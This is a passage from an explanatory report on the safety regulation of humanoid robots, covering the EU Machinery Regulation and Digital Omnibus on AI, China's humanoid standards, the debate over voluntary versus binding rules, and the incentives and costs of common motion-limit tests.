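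The Regulation also gives makers a reason to keep the limit separate from the model. An independent body must assess any component with self-evolving behaviour that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. A learned controller above a conventional safety-rated drive doesn't need this assessment, and the maker can usually declare the robot compliant itself. The assessment could also be difficult. Intertek (2025) says that mature tools and harmonised standards for validating such behaviour don't yet exist, and that ISO 13849 calls for behaviour that is defined, traceable and repeatable. A drive that stops a joint at 1.85 rad/s meets those criteria regardless of which model sends it commands.

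Two less noticed requirements in Annex III of the European Union's Regulation could affect humanoids. The instructions must state the conditions in which a machine is stable, including during foreseeable breakdowns, and sales literature must not contradict the instructions on health and safety. An advertisement that shows a robot handing a drink to a child could therefore breach the second requirement if the robot's instructions tell people to stay three metres away.

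Makers will have to meet these requirements before the matching standards are ready. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* lists a project, begun in January 2026, to adopt ISO 25785-1 as a European standard. If the European standard appears in mid-2028, the Regulation will already have applied for about 18 months. Until a harmonised standard gives them a presumption of conformity, makers of walking robots can still sell in the EU, but each must show for itself that its robot is safe. The European Commission can adopt its own common specifications when standards are missing.

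### The Digital Omnibus and the AI Act

Until this summer, some machines faced a second set of rules under the AI Act. A learned safety component that needed independent assessment would have counted as high-risk AI, with separate requirements for areas such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

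The AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to products in Section B, so similar requirements have to come through each product's own law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the move is meant to avoid overlaps and inconsistent interpretations. A robot may still come under the Act if its AI also does something on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, such as evaluating workers.

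The change has little effect on shared motion limits, because the AI Act never contained any. It does make section 1.2.1 more important, and that section is short and general. Committees are still drafting the standards that will determine what a "movement space" means for a walking robot and how a laboratory should test one.

### China's standards

China has approved standards specifically for humanoid robots, while ISO's is still a draft. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the country's market regulator approved six. One gives general rules, and another covers simulators for testing. The other four cover how a humanoid perceives its surroundings, makes plans, controls its motion and carries out tasks. The perception standard is "recommended", so following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Unitree,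 UBTECH and Xiaomi helped to draft it.

One of the six standards covers testing, but only in simulation. A simulated test can compare how robots plan and move, but it cannot show that a physical robot's drive will stop a joint when a sensor freezes. Gasgoo mentions no numerical limit on speed, force or acceleration in any of the six. The motion control standard is the most likely to contain one, but its title could equally refer to how accurately a robot walks. The perception standard covers function and performance, partly to make products easier to compare.

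Many more standards are planned in China. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft from China's industry ministry that aims for at least 100 key standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies putting them into practice. The draft includes safety governance and methods for testing and grading capabilities. Public comment closed on 23 September.

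These plans build on a framework that the ministry released in February 2026. Such a framework mostly sets out which standards to write, and the ministry was still consulting on the list six months later, though Robot Today calls it a complete national standard system. The framework grades a robot's intelligence from level 1 to level 5. A robot keeps its grade wherever it is used, whereas the assessment in North America covers a robot doing a particular job in a particular place. An intelligence grade gives little information about motion limits, since a highly capable robot can still have a faulty brake.

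### Voluntary, binding or later

Many of the companies that build these robots want to write the rules themselves. In *Safeguarding America’s Humanoid Future*, Agility Robotics asks the US government to favour voluntary standards over prescriptive regulation. Its co-founder Damion Shelton made a similar case to the US Senate, arguing that working first in controlled sites lets companies gain experience and develop responsible standards before robots go elsewhere (Shelton (2026), in *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*). He added that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data".

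Agility has good reasons to prefer this course. Its engineers know how walking robots fail, and its chief executive says the company is helping to draft the new standards, according to OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus*. Agility would also have more influence over a voluntary standard than over a law. If it wants the public to trust its data, it could start by publishing the figures it has not yet given for Digit 5, including how often the robot fails to detect a person.

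The case for binding rules is that a voluntary standard restrains only the companies that choose to follow it. Shelton himself told the Senate that security researchers had found a flaw in a Chinese humanoid that allowed remote takeover, and that the robot was on sale in the US for less than $20,000. A voluntary standard would not keep such a robot off the market, but a binding requirement for a speed limit that no remote command can change would at least restrict what an intruder could do with it. Agility's paper proposes tariffs and stricter data security policies to counter Chinese competition, but no compulsory safety test.

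Agence Europe's *MEPs tighten control conditions on AI-driven machines* reports that in May 2022, while the Machinery Regulation was still a proposal, the European Parliament's internal market committee backed stricter third-party requirements for risky products, including machines with AI. In the United States, politicians have concentrated on competition with China. The Robot Report describes a new partnership between Congress members and robotics executives whose stated goals are less reliance on foreign suppliers, more domestic manufacturing and more jobs, but do not include safety.

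Voluntary standards and binding law can be combined, as in Europe, where a binding law already backs the voluntary robot standards. Without such a law, voluntary standards depend on customers to insist on them.

A different worry is that early rules will freeze designs. Novanta lists overly prescriptive requirements among the main dangers for ISO 25785-1 and wants the standard to define safe outcomes while letting makers choose how to achieve them. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore report that companies consulted in Singapore also opposed rigid rules. Prather and Keller, by contrast, argue that many requirements in existing robot standards are so loose that they don't even set a target success rate for detecting people nearby.

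A precise test can satisfy both sides if it measures the result. "The joint never exceeds its declared speed, even with a frozen sensor" is precise enough for a laboratory to check, and a maker can meet it with any motor, chip or model. Prather and Keller want standards to cover the balance controller's internal workings by specifying how far ahead it must predict the robot's motion. This is riskier because some walking networks make no explicit prediction, so the requirement could exclude a design that balances well.

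### What could move makers

Access to a larger market is probably makers' strongest incentive to adopt common tests. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, told Nikkei Asia that all humanoids have to work in cells that keep people away, and that the real market lies outside them (OODA Loop's *Safety still the main hurdle for humanoid robot industry, says Agility CEO*). Oitzman argues that makers cannot safely deploy humanoids around people until the new standards are ratified. A maker that could prove its robots stay within their safety limits would have a selling point its rivals lacked. Once several makers could prove this, a common test would let customers compare them.

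Large buyers could create demand for common tests sooner than legislators could. Agility's customers include Amazon, GXO, Toyota and Schaeffler, and any of them could write a test into a purchase contract. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore say buyers currently cannot tell "hobby-grade" robots from "industrial-safe" ones. Demonstrations don't help much because, as Koetsier observes, a polished video shows what a robot can do in good conditions. But buyers may not ask for tests, since machinery customers hardly ever asked for the door switches that were hardest to bypass.

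Liability gives makers another reason to keep evidence. The revised EU Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts order makers to disclose relevant evidence. If a maker does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A maker with a complete evidence pack could show which limit was active and whether it held. A claimant could use the same evidence to prove their case, so some companies may prefer to record no more than the law requires.

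Insurers could price that risk. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore say the lack of an international liability framework for robots that learn after deployment is holding back both adoption and insurance. They also report that nobody knows whether certification would relieve a maker of responsibility. An insurer with no accident history for humanoids could use the results of a common test to set premiums, but only if better results predicted fewer or smaller claims, which nobody has the data to show yet.

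Accredited laboratories can run the same test for competing makers and keep the details confidential. Agility Robotics says its Digit robot has approval from an OSHA-recognised laboratory, which helped it sell the robot more widely. Digit still had to work inside its cell after the approval, so a certificate is useful to a buyer only if it names the hazards the laboratory tested for.

### What holds them back

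Testing adds the most to the cost of each robot for small makers. If a full set of tests for one model costs $100,000, a company that sells 10,000 robots adds $10 to the cost of each, but one that sells 100 adds $1,000, or 5% of the price of a $20,000 humanoid. Prather and Keller counted more than 160 models from over 120 companies in 2025, and few of those companies can have sold many robots. Makers would also have to pay for repeat tests after changing the firmware or the brakes. Putting the limits in a separate drive would reduce these costs, because several robot models could use the same tested drive.

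The price of the standards is a smaller obstacle for companies, since a copy costs far less than a day of laboratory work. Price matters more if anyone is to be able to rerun the tests, because a student, journalist or volunteer developer of open-source robot software may have to buy several documents to learn what a pass means. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about toy safety, that an overriding public interest justified access to harmonised standards, but the ruling does not cover standards outside EU law.

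Secrecy is harder to overcome, because logs of commands and interventions can reveal how a model behaves and where it performs poorly, and makers use operational data to improve their models. ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore warn that companies may hesitate to share even the data needed for safety validation. A maker could publish its declared limits, the test procedure and a summary of every run, and give the full logs only to the laboratory. Outsiders could then repeat the test on a robot they had bought, without seeing the model.

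Rival national systems could make companies pay for similar work twice. Robot Today expects that a Chinese humanoid's intelligence grade would not count in the United States, where the installer would have to assess the robot again. A common test would have to include China, since Koetsier puts its share of the humanoid market at 95%. China also takes part in ISO's work and leads an ISO project on humanoid datasets.

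The systems could still share measurements. If an external encoder shows that a joint stopped 205 milliseconds after the drive tripped, the result is equally useful in China and the United States, even if the two countries set different limits. Accreditation bodies in many countries already recognise one another's laboratories. Cybersecurity offers a partial precedent, since the Chinese, American, European and ISO frameworks all now treat a hacked robot as a physical danger, according to Robot Today. For motion limits, regulators would first have to agree on what to measure and how to report it. Each could then apply its own pass mark.
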